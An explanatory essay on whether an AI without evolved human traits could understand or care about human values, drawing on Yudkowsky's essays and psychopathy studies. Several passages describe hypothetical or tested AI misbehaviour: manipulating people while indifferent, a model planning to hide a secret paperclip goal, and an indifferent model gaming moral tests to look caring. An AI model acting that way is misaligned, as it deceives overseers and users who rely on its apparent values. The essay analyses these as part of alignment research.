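# Do evolved human quirks matter for understanding human values, or for caring about them?

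## The two claims and how to test them

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want them to. Since the late 2000s, some writers on alignment have argued that this is hard partly because of where human values come from. On their account, people care about strangers, laugh at jokes and get bored because natural selection shaped one line of primates under one set of conditions, and an AI has no such history. Readers have drawn two different conclusions from this: that an AI will fail to understand what people value, or that it may understand perfectly well and not care.

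People often wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess at the reason in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. They suggest that hominids who lived by alliances and betrayals had to predict one another. Brains are very hard to predict, but each hominid had a brain much like its neighbours' and could use it as a template, imagining that it had a neighbour's preferences and knowledge and seeing what thoughts followed. This pretending was not completely separate from the hominid's own feelings, so imagining a neighbour's crushed toe caused it a pang too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this story oversimplified, and critics have challenged the template account of empathy altogether, but it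 is good enough to pose the problem.

An AI has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it can't discover that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It has to learn this from scratch, as a fact about a kind of creature unlike itself. If it learns to predict correctly that the person will hop, swear, clutch the foot and resent anyone who laughs, then all it lacks is the wince a human feels at someone else's pain. In humans, the same machinery produces both the prediction and the wince, but a mind that predicts some other way could have the first without the second. Yudkowsky and Soares make a comparison with robot arms, which work fine without blood because blood solves a problem that only biological arms have. On that comparison, the wince is part of how humans predict pain, and an AI can predict pain without it.

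### Knowing and caring

An evolved quirk is a feature of human brains or drives that arose from particular conditions in our ancestry and that other minds could lack. The representation claim is that a mind without these quirks cannot accurately represent what humans value. The motivation claim is that such a mind will not come to care about what humans value, however well it represents it. A mind cares about something if it has a lasting disposition to act for that thing's own sake, across situations and even when other aims conflict. Either claim could be true without the other.

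| A mind without the evolved quirks... | ...comes to care about what humans value | ...does not come to care |
|---|---|---|
| ...can represent human values accurately | Both claims are false. The mind knows that the toe hurts and wants to help. | Only the motivation claim is true. The mind knows that the toe hurts, and this doesn't move it. |
| ...cannot represent them accurately | Only the representation claim is true. The mind wants to help and gets wrong what would help. | Both claims are true. The mind has a poor idea of what people want and no wish to provide it. |

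People often care about others without understanding them accurately. For example, an owner who loves a dog can poison it by feeding it chocolate as a treat.

The writers who have pressed these arguments hardest expect AI built with current methods to end up with motives disastrous for humans. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Soares has led it, and Rob Bensinger, a third author in the dispute, worked there explaining its research to outsiders. In his 2022 essay *niceness is unnatural*, Soares gives one of the plainest statements of the link to evolution, writing that empathy and other critical parts of human niceness seem "critically dependent on quirks in the human architecture". This is a claim about what makes people nice, and it leaves open whether a mind without those quirks could describe niceness correctly.

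Another page of the book's supplement, *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, explicitly separates understanding human values from caring about them. It argues that an AI can understand a moral precept without any motive to act on it, just as people who study evolutionary biology learn about the process that made them without starting to donate to every sperm or egg bank they can find. This is good evidence that understanding can exist without motivation, but much weaker evidence about how often that will happen in a system that people deliberately train to be helpful, since nobody trained biology students to maximise their offspring.

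People have made both claims for years, often in the same conversation. In a 2022 discussion thread, *How Might an Alignment Attractor Look like?*, one commenter was delighted that language models had picked up a nuanced understanding of human values just from reading the internet. Another wrote that an unaligned AI might understand human values better than an aligned one, because the knowledge is useful for deceiving people, but that it won't care about them. The second view is compatible with the first. A third commenter rejected the premise behind both claims, calling it "very, very wrong" to assume that humans learn their values through "weird quirks" of evolved cognition. If humans learn their values mostly through a simple, general process, then an AI may not be missing anything important, and both claims lose most of their support.

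### How strong is each claim?

"An AI without our quirks won't be kind" could mean at least three things, and the same goes for "won't understand us".

The strongest reading is that no mind without the quirk could ever represent human values, or ever care about them. A single clear counterexample would refute this. A weaker reading is that most minds that develop without the quirk, and without anyone steering them, will fail to represent human values or to care about them. Testing this means checking how often minds succeed across many systems, because one counterexample does little to refute it. A third reading is that engineers would struggle to produce either result on purpose without the quirk, which can be tested by how reliably they succeed when they try.

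Something can be unlikely to arise by default and still be easy to make on purpose. Nature almost never produces a wheel and axle, but any workshop can make one. If kindness in AI is like that, its rarity among all possible minds is no great worry, because AI companies aren't picking minds at random.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold two weaker versions of the motivation claim, not the strict one. In *Human Values Are Contingent* they write that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species turned out to care about outsiders like us. They think kindness is even less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI trained on synthetic challenges and the prediction of human text, which is the "unlikely" version. They also hold the "hard on purpose" version. Getting AIs to want the right things robustly "doesn't seem theoretically impossible" to them, and they would expect researchers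 to find workable tricks given many decades and unlimited retries, but researchers have neither. A single kind AI would therefore not refute them, but evidence that developers can produce kindness easily and repeatedly, and that it lasts under pressure, would count heavily against them.

They are even less demanding about representation. They say an AI must learn "from scratch" how humans work, which assumes that it can learn. The submarine they mention gets through the water without swimming, so it does the job by other means.

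### What training supplies

Nearly all the recent evidence comes from language models, which developers build in two stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict a large body of text, such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's behaviour with further examples or rewards, for instance to encourage helpful, accurate answers and discourage harmful ones. Post-training is a broader term for all the work done after pretraining, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from it.

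Pretraining bears most directly on the representation claim, because much text is hard to predict without knowing what people want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, before any fine-tuning. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has been secretly pursuing for months. In the model's completion, David chooses his ambition over his friend and writes a lukewarm reference. To produce this, the model has to keep track of what Linda wants, what David wants, and what Linda doesn't know, but it doesn't have to be on Linda's side. A model that is good at predicting text will write the betrayal as readily as the loyal version if the story makes betrayal likely.

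*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a serious objection to treating knowledge and motive as separate here. It argues that the two are inseparable in language models because text written by people carries their values along with their facts. A model that learns to imitate human argument picks up both, and whatever selects its answers selects for being correct and being good at once. The paper applies this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip scenario, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips consumes everything else to make more of them. According to the paper, a language model would look for resources, machinery and techniques for making paperclips, and there is zero chance that it would settle on the monstrous plan as a satisfactory solution.

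If that were right, the table's cell for minds that know and don't care would be empty for language models, and even the weaker forms of the motivation claim would be false of them. The argument has some force, since human text contains far more sensible advice about manufacturing than plans for ending the world. But "zero" is too strong. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which someone began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model filled in making paperclips as the goal and went on to plan how to keep it hidden. They attribute this to stories about rogue AI in the training text, which is probably correct, and completing a sentence is far from acting on such a goal. Still, it means that a model learns from human text to produce villains as well as good advice, and which of them governs its behaviour depends on the rest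 of training.

### When evidence bears on a claim

A test result is evidence for one hypothesis over another to the extent that the result is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, three models answer moral questions that each have two possible answers. The caring model answers correctly 95% of the time. The knowing but indifferent model has learned the same facts about what people approve of and answers correctly 94% of the time. The ignorant model guesses and is right 50% of the time. An examiner doesn't know which model is answering and considers each equally likely. The model answers ten questions, all correctly.

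| Model | Chance of one correct answer | Chance of ten in a row | Examiner's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 95% | 59.9% | 52.6% |
| Knowing but indifferent | 94% | 53.9% | 47.3% |
| Ignorant | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The ten answers favour caring over ignorance by about 613 to 1, but they favour caring over indifference by only about 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

More questions of the same kind hardly help. Each correct answer is slight evidence of caring, but each mistake is stronger evidence of indifference, because the indifferent model makes mistakes 6% of the time and the caring one 5%. If the model is the caring one, the examiner should expect to need about 3,200 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 over indifference, even on the generous assumption that the accuracy rates of 95% and 94% are exactly right.

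The examiner can learn more from situations in which helping someone gets in the way of the model's assigned task. Suppose the caring model helps in 80% of them and the indifferent one in 40%. Ten helpful acts in a row would then favour caring by 1,024 to 1. The 40% is the weak point, because an indifferent model that recognises the test and has some reason to look good will help more often. As its rate approaches 80%, the evidence for caring disappears.

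So correct moral answers from a language model are strong evidence against the representation claim, at least for the values that the questions cover. The claim is that a mind without the evolved quirks cannot understand human values, so the answers count against it even if the model got its understanding second hand, from text written by people with the quirks. The same answers are little evidence for or against the motivation claim.

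Most published tests of models' morality are closer to the ten questions than to the ten situations. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing tests and found that they rely on ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features, and that they score the verdict more than the reasoning. Their own method also scores whether a model identifies the relevant features, weighs them, gives reasons for them, combines them into a judgment and recognizes when information is missing. This method tests moral reasoning better, but a capable but indifferent model could still pass.

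Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, looked at choices instead. They put nine frontier models into three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site, finds a leak, and has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, it can sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because of the cost. They wrote each scenario in five wordings with the same morally relevant facts, at five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times. With the stakes held fixed, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points.

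Both options in these dilemmas were designed to be defensible, so a changed answer isn't in itself a moral error. But caring has to hold across situations, so a disposition that a paraphrase can reverse isn't caring. It doesn't look like settled indifference either. The invented example assumed that each model had a fixed chance of answering correctly and that its ten answers were independent. Neither assumption may hold for real models. If all ten questions share a style of wording that happens to suit the model, the ten answers could provide little more evidence than one, and a single correct answer favours caring over ignorance by only 1.9 to 1.

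## Yudkowsky's early essays on sympathy and wishes (2007–2009)

Most of the arguments in this dispute go back to a few essays that Yudkowsky posted between November 2007 and January 2009 on Overcoming Bias, a blog where he wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson. This was about a decade before large language models, and the AI he usually had in mind was an expected utility maximiser, a program that scores every possible outcome and takes the action with the highest score on average. Such a program keeps what it has learned about the world separate from how it scores outcomes, so it could learn a great deal about people without its aims changing.

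### Where human values came from

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why creatures shaped by natural selection would invent condoms. Selection spreads genes according to a single measure, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of an organism's genes reach later generations, including the copies that relatives carry. He thinks an animal could in principle care only about this measure. It would not need to feel hunger, because it would eat in order to survive and leave offspring, and it would give up sweets as soon as they started doing harm.

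Brains that learn from rewards evolved long before brains that plan, which is why humans don't pursue genetic fitness as their only goal. An animal that can't foresee winter won't eat fat in autumn so that it can have young later, but it will eat fat if fat tastes good, and animals with that taste left more young. When hominids began to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. Selection works by small changes to existing brains, so it couldn't replace all those rewards with one goal, and that goal would have required a concept no human had before the twentieth century. So people want sugar, sex, status and music, and love their children, whether or not any of this helps them reproduce. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire".

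This supports a premise of both the representation claim and the motivation claim, that human values are numerous and owe a lot to accident, but it doesn't establish either one. A mind with a different history probably wouldn't arrive at the same values by itself, but it might still learn what they are. English irregular verbs are also accidents of history, and no rule predicts that the past tense of "go" is "went", yet foreigners and language models learn them. On motivation, contraception is the same kind of evidence as the biologists who don't donate to every sperm bank.

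### Predicting people without sympathy

Yudkowsky addresses both claims most directly in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), where he takes opposite views of them. The essay contains an early version of the story about the crushed toe. He defines empathy as using one's own brain as a template for someone else's, and sympathy as being moved by what the other person feels, as in the wince. He thinks humans have no alternative to empathy, because nobody could work out a brain from scratch in a lifetime. He also suggests that sympathy spread because a mother who winced when her child winced would help it in many situations without needing a definition of what the child wanted, and that the same reflex later made people good allies.

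An AI could model a person without using its own mind as a template. It could run the model as a separate program, perhaps with quite different algorithms, and keep the results apart from its own state. "You don't need to become your shoes to understand your shoes," Yudkowsky writes. This directly contradicts the representation claim, at least for a sufficiently capable AI. But his own premise suggests that a mind of roughly human ability would be at a serious disadvantage if its brain were not similar to the one it was modeling.

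For the motivation claim, he imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and isn't yet strong enough to have everything its own way. It has to deal with people, so it models how they will react and does whatever makes them feel favourable towards it. It might smile when it makes a paperclip, if smiling helps. He suggests picturing how it sees people by imagining being a woodsaw with levers, some of which produce coins and one of which might fire a bullet.

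Yudkowsky defined the paperclip agent as indifferent to people, so the example isn't evidence of how often real AI systems would be indifferent. His evidence on that point is an evolutionary account in which humans got sympathy through mirroring, kinship and alliances, none of which an AI would have. If this account is right, it rules out one route to caring but leaves others open, including deliberate training. Yudkowsky told a reader at the time that human sympathy was only one way for a mind to be friendly, and not the most reliable one. He also allowed that a significant fraction of intelligent alien species might have sympathy, since something that evolved once could evolve again. So even in 2009 he didn't hold the strict version of the motivation claim, that no mind without our quirks could ever care.

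### The mother in the burning building

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is about a machine with no mind. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a wheelchair outside a burning building while their elderly mother is trapped inside. The reader has an Outcome Pump in their pocket, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen thing happens. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If the chance of a reset is 99% when a coin lands heads and 1% when it lands tails, a fair coin will end up tails 99 times in 100. The final odds of an outcome are its ordinary odds multiplied by the chance of no reset.

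The pump doesn't accept instructions in English, so the user holds up a photo of the mother's head and shoulders, uses the scanner to pick out the rest of her body, and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her broken body into the air, rapidly increasing its distance from the centre.

Some invented numbers show why the pump favours the explosion. Suppose the chance that an outcome stands is one in a million at the centre of the building and rises tenfold with every ten metres from there.

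| What happens to her | Ordinary chance | Distance from centre | Chance that the pump lets it stand | Final chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 89.99% | 0 m | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8% |
| A firefighter carries her out | 10% | 20 m | 1 in 10,000 | 9.0% |
| An explosion throws her out | 0.01% | 60 m | Certain | 90.2% |

The explosion starts out a thousand times less likely than the firefighter and ends up ten times more likely. Distance was a decent stand-in for rescue among the outcomes the user had in mind. But the pump searches all the outcomes physics allows, and the ones with the greatest distance aren't rescues.

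The wish didn't specify that she should be alive. Adding this isn't enough, because she could survive with terrible burns, or escape unhurt because a passer-by died getting her out. Each correction rules out only the kind of accident that prompted it. The pump also has a regret button and is designed to avoid any future in which the user presses it, but a burning beam that falls on the user before they can reach the button satisfies that condition. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He thinks the information involved is finite, but not small.

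The parable is about value specification, the task of producing a usable function or description that picks out the outcomes humans value. This is separate from both the representation claim and the motivation claim, since the pump has no understanding of mothers, right or wrong, and nobody would expect it to care about one. Whether Yudkowsky also meant to predict what an AI would fail to understand became a bitter dispute in 2023. Taken by itself, the story illustrates how much a person would have to write down to specify what they value for a powerful machine.

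A firefighter doesn't need the full description in writing. "Get my mother out!" is enough when the listener already knows what people want for their mothers and wants it too. An AI that had learned human values accurately would contain the long description that the wish left out, so nobody would have to write it. The AI would still need to act on that description, and the pump example doesn't show whether it would.

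### Why a boundary can depend on who draws it

People who can't describe what they want can often give examples of it. In August 2008 Yudkowsky published two consecutive essays on why he thought examples would also fail.

Yudkowsky began with the example of poison. Nobody can tell just by looking at hemlock and carrots which is poisonous, but giving some to a person would test it. Now suppose that one poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys most of the brain but leaves enough for the body to go on breathing in a hospital. Both destroy an organ, but most people would call only the second fatal. They draw the line there because they care much more about a person's mind than about a kidney, not because of any fact of chemistry. Even they find some cases hard. Terri Schiavo was an American woman whose severe brain damage led to years of litigation over whether to withdraw her feeding tube.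 People who agreed about the state of her brain disagreed about whether withdrawing the tube would be murder.

Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. The same word can therefore name a natural category for one person and an unnatural one for another. To an office worker, a paperclip is something that holds papers together, so anyone can test a doubtful case. Someone who valued paperclips for their own sake would have to decide whether a paperclip-shaped molecule counted, and no experiment would settle it. Much later, Yudkowsky classed human values as what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them.

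No human evolved to treasure paperclips. If someone who did treasure them would find it just as hard to teach an AI the boundary of "paperclip", the difficulty comes from having values at all, whether or not they are evolved quirks.

A boundary can depend on someone's values and still be learnable by people who don't share them. A supplier who isn't Jewish can learn which foods are kosher, mostly by studying the rules and the people who apply them rather than the food. A supplier who knows both well could make a fair guess at what rabbis will say about meat grown in a laboratory. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021) separates two cases that are easy to confuse. Someone may want their concepts to predict certain facts well, even if another mind would be interested in different facts, or they may want the concept itself to have certain features. "Fatal poison" looks like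 the first case. An outsider who knows that people care whether a mind survives can sort most poisons as those people would.

### The smile classifier

The next essay criticised Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In 2001 Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the built-in emotional values of much smarter machines. Yudkowsky objected in a book chapter that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered that by the time such an AI existed, recognisers would be more accurate than any human and would certainly not make a mistake that is obvious to people today. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he added that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, which separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving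 them, with one type of neural network.

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky replies that noticing a difference between two pictures is easy, but deciding whether it matters is not. Suppose people train an AI on pictures, labelling three smiles positive and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car negative. Years later the AI encounters a molecular smiley face. One possible classifier counts it as a smile and another doesn't, yet both agree with every training label. The AI's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others, determines which one it learns.

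He supports this by counting possible concepts. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept either includes or excludes each picture, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. If the pictures were only two pixels on a side, there would be 16 possible pictures and 65,536 possible concepts. After a teacher labels ten of those pictures, 64 concepts still fit all the labels. For any of the other six pictures, 32 of those concepts include it and 32 exclude it. A learner without some bias therefore can't infer anything about an eleventh picture from ten correct labels.

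Yudkowsky also retells an old story about tanks. Army researchers took 100 photos of forest with camouflaged tanks and 100 of forest without, and trained a neural network on half of them. It classified the other half perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had taken the tank photos on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admits that he never found a source for the story, and it is probably a legend, but neural networks do make this kind of mistake. Testing the network on new photos wouldn't expose the mistake if they had the same pattern of weather.

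The counting argument shows that a learner needs a bias, but it doesn't show whether any actual learner's bias is a bad match for human concepts. One early commenter complained that Yudkowsky's argument, followed through, would mean induction could never work, when it often does. This is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky says only that a match isn't guaranteed, though he was clearly pessimistic about getting one. His example of an absurd shortcut was making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games. Readers who returned to the essay in the 2020s pointed out that neural networks now play chess well. One of them asked a language model about the molecular smiley face, and the model didn't make the mistake.

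### Could an AI learn the boundary?

These two essays can be read as claiming only that a limited set of labelled examples fits many concepts, so nobody can be sure which one the AI has learned, or as claiming that a mind without human values won't form the right concept at all. The second reading would be a version of the representation claim.

Good evidence supports the more modest reading. The argument applies to tanks and paperclips as much as to happiness, and it doesn't depend on a missing evolved quirk. Yudkowsky describes the gap between training and reality as unpatchable but not unsolvable. Towards the end of *Magical Categories*, he supposes that Hibbard gives the AI a concept that covers exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. The AI would seem to work while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful enough,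 it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. The disaster comes from making smiles the goal, even though the AI has the right concept of a smile.

Other passages are harder to reconcile with that reading. Yudkowsky writes that novices think the difficulty is coercing an AI into doing what people want, when "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". Someone who expects the AI to understand perfectly and not care would be unlikely to describe the problem that way. His remarks on Schiavo also describe more than a shortage of examples. An AI could not learn from any number of pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks whether turning off life support is murder, because nobody was on life support then and the relevant considerations never affected how anyone would label the pictures. But this limit applies to one kind of evidence, and an AI that had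 read the court filings and the newspapers would have much more than labeled pictures to learn from.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, pressed Yudkowsky on this in the comments, writing that a sufficiently intelligent machine with a wide range of input would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness. He suspected that giving the machine these as goals wouldn't be very hard, since people could open its "brain" and work out how. Yudkowsky agreed that even an unfriendly AI would have highly accurate models of how humans reason about morality, because it would need them to manipulate people. But he denied that it would ever think about what is "actually right", roughly meaning what people would conclude if they knew the facts and had a long time to reflect.

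He argued for this with the example of a locked safe. If Bob believes the safe contains a diamond but can't open it, anyone who wants to predict what Bob will do needs to know about his belief, but not whether the diamond is really there. Similarly, an AI that plans to soon be rid of humanity needs to know what people believe and what they can be talked into, but has no reason to work out what they would think in a thousand years.

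That is a weak version of the representation claim. It covers only idealised values, and the AI is assumed to have an accurate picture of the values people actually express and act on. The claim is also that the AI has no reason to work out the idealised values, not that it couldn't. Yudkowsky even thought that an AI with this picture might have little more to work out. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was for an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, and he said that much of its point was that the AI could learn most of what it needed by looking at humans.

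The safe is also a poor model of how people behave, because people often do find out what was hidden from them. They discover that they were wrong, apologise, overturn verdicts and change their minds, often within days and often in writing. A system that has to predict such text does better if it can work out what people conclude once they learn the facts, so it has some reason to model moral reflection as far as people have carried it. Yudkowsky's argument still has force for moral reflection over the next thousand years, because there is no text from that period to predict.

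The two readings fit together better if the AI changes over time, so that communication is the problem at first and indifference is the problem later. Replying to another reader of *Magical Categories* some years later, Bensinger wrote that the worry had always been that a superintelligence would know what people want and be indifferent to it, not that it would be ignorant of morality. The AI that started the process of building it, though, would only need to be a competent programmer, and might understand morality no better than people do, or worse. By the time its successors understood morality, it would be too late to change what they cared about.

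The account assumes that an AI's goals are settled before it understands people well. Hibbard's plan followed that order, with simple recognisers first and intelligence later. Language models are mostly trained in the reverse order. Pretraining gives them a detailed picture of what people value before fine-tuning shapes what they do, so the worry about a childlike AI guessing from a few labelled pictures applies much less to them. This doesn't affect the face-copying argument, which already assumes that the AI's concept is perfect.

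## Do psychopaths know right from wrong? (studies from 1995)

Yudkowsky's paperclip agent understands people and is indifferent to them, but only because he defined it that way. Pessimists about AI, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, also have a real-life example. *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?* compares AIs with sociopaths and serial killers. Lecturing such a person on ethics all day would do no good if neither morality nor empathy moved them.

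Researchers mostly study psychopathy, which overlaps with what people call sociopathy. In prisons and secure hospitals, they usually measure it with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist. A clinician interviews the person, reads their records and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. The usual threshold for calling someone a psychopath is 25 or 30 out of 40. The checklist covers callousness and lack of remorse, so people get the label partly because they seem not to care, but it doesn't test whether they know right from wrong.

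### Moral rules and conventions

Small children say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. Talking in class breaks a convention, a practice that keeps a group's behaviour uniform, while pulling hair is a moral transgression because it harms someone. According to the psychologist Blair, healthy children distinguish the two from the age of 39 months.

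In 1995 Blair gave this test to a small group of psychopaths. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes them as psychiatric hospital patients legally classed as having "Psychopathic Disorder". They struggled to tell the two kinds of transgression apart. Blair argued that because they lacked empathy, a victim's suffering didn't strike them as a special reason against an act, so hitting someone seemed wrong only in the way that parking on a double yellow line is wrong. This is a small-scale example of the representation claim, in which people who lack a human trait lack some knowledge as a result.

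However, as the philosopher Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame*, Blair's patients tended to say that no transgression was acceptable, even if the authorities permitted it. Someone who thinks the rule against hitting is just another convention should make the opposite mistake and say that hitting is fine when the authorities permit it. Blair thought the patients were trying to look reformed because they wanted to be released. That is plausible, but if so, we can learn little from their answers about what they know.

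Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the offenders that exactly half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules and asked them to pick out which, so that nobody could impress the examiners by pretending to condemn everything. The total psychopathy score did not predict how well an offender did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation and that offenders with higher scores on the emotional part of the checklist did worse.

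Levy objects that this was a different test. Blair asked his patients what they themselves thought was wrong, while Aharoni and colleagues asked which acts normal people would consider wrong. An anthropologist can answer the second question about a culture whose morality they reject. The difference matters a lot for whether psychopaths deserve full blame for what they do, which is Levy's question. It matters much less for the representation claim, which is about knowing people's values, not sharing them. A better reason for caution is that the offenders knew how many acts belonged in each group, which made the task easier.

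### Would you push the man?

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, used harder questions, to which society has no agreed answer. They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, and to 35 healthy men. Seven dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to divert a trolley away from five people and towards one. The other fourteen involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body.

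Most people are more willing to flip the switch than to push the man. A larger group of Dutch people, who answered online, said yes to 75% of the impersonal dilemmas and 37% of the personal ones. All three groups of men showed the same preference, with no significant difference between them. The psychopaths also scored about as well as the others on a questionnaire about the importance of things like keeping promises and not stealing. On a separate stress test, the psychopaths' levels of the hormone cortisol did not rise significantly, while the other groups' levels did. Cima and colleagues concluded that people can make these moral judgements without normal emotional responses, and that psychopaths know what is right but don't care.

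The title is stronger than the evidence. With groups of 14 and 35 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The psychopaths were on average more willing to cause harm in eight of the eleven personal dilemmas where it would benefit other people, and in four of those the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. This could easily be chance, but it could also be a real difference that the study was too small to confirm.

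The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone cared. Cima and colleagues inferred the psychopaths' indifference from their diagnoses and crimes, but the other offenders had committed similar crimes. Among the non-psychopathic offenders, 83% had committed murder or a sexual offence, compared with 65% of the psychopaths. If such crimes showed indifference, the non-psychopathic offenders would be indifferent too.

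The wording of the question may matter too. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you...?", which is about what a person would do, not what is right. Tassy and colleagues asked 102 students both kinds of question in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013). Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would harm one person to save several, but no more likely to say that it was acceptable. This is what one would expect if psychopathy affects motives more than knowledge. But the students were answering a questionnaire about hypothetical trolley problems, so their answers had no consequences for them.

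### What the reviews found

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The studies used either dilemmas like the footbridge or tests that score the reasons people give for a moral decision. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). If both follow a bell curve, a person who is above average in psychopathy has about a 54% chance of also being above average in unusual answers, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was only 0.03 in the unpublished studies, so 0.14 may be too high.

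This is good evidence against the popular idea that psychopaths are morally blind, but weaker evidence that they understand morality perfectly. Only about a tenth of the participants came from forensic or psychiatric samples, and most of the rest were students and members of the public who had rated their own personalities. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the abnormal answer, though many moral philosophers think it is the correct one. Their analysis didn't include the test that Blair and Aharoni used. They repeat a remark from 1962 that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music", and consider it a serious possibility that psychopaths understand morality but care little about it, though this hasn't been established.

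Other research suggests that knowing right from wrong isn't neatly separate from caring about it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. In *Emotion-based learning systems and the development of morality*, Blair (2017) still argues that important parts of moral judgement depend on emotional learning.

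Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and three colleagues challenged a more basic assumption, that psychopaths lack empathy. Their 2025 paper, summarised in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, reviewed 66 studies that tested the empathy of people assessed with the Hare checklist. Only 182 of the 1,672 reported effects, or about 11%, were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual threshold. Larsen and colleagues concluded that there is little evidence that psychopaths' capacities for empathy are different from other people's.

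This general verdict is probably too quick, because a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference. Many of the tests asked people to describe their own empathy, and glib, deceitful people may not do so honestly. Others asked them to name the emotion on a face, which tests whether they can recognise fear, not whether it bothers them. By the definitions used here, doing well on such a test is a sign of empathy, while the pessimists' example requires only that psychopaths lack sympathy. *Rational, emotional, or both?* offers an account that fits many of these results, which is that psychopaths can respond to emotional information when they attend to it but don't seem to use it when they then make decisions.

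The evidence about conduct is better. *Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*, a set of meta-analyses of decisions about money, found that people with higher levels of psychopathy cooperate less. But Larsen and colleagues note that many reviews have found that psychopaths benefit from rehabilitation in much the same way as other offenders. This casts doubt on the idea that psychopaths don't respond to any intervention, although rehabilitation may work by changing habits and incentives without making anyone care more.

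Psychopaths can mostly say what other people consider right and wrong, but on average they behave worse than their answers would suggest. Researchers haven't shown that psychopaths' moral knowledge is fully intact, or identified exactly what psychopaths are missing.

### Can someone judge an act wrong and not mind doing it?

Philosophers took an interest in these studies because they bear on a much older question, whether someone can sincerely judge that it would be wrong to lie to a friend but feel no reluctance to do it. According to motivational internalism, this can't happen. In the strong version that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* describes, anyone who makes a moral judgement necessarily has some motive to act on it, although other motives, such as self-interest, may outweigh it.

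If internalism is true, it seems that no mind could know that hurting people is wrong and be wholly unmoved. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that evidence from brain injuries refutes this strong form of internalism. She also argued that weaker forms, such as the claim that moral beliefs motivate people whose minds are working normally, are uninteresting.

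Roskies's evidence came from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. The most famous person with this kind of injury is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his skull in 1848. Such patients often keep their intelligence and can reason about what they ought to do, yet they make bad decisions in many parts of their lives. Neurologists have called the condition "acquired sociopathy". Roskies interprets these patients as believing that they ought to do something but having no motive at all to do it.

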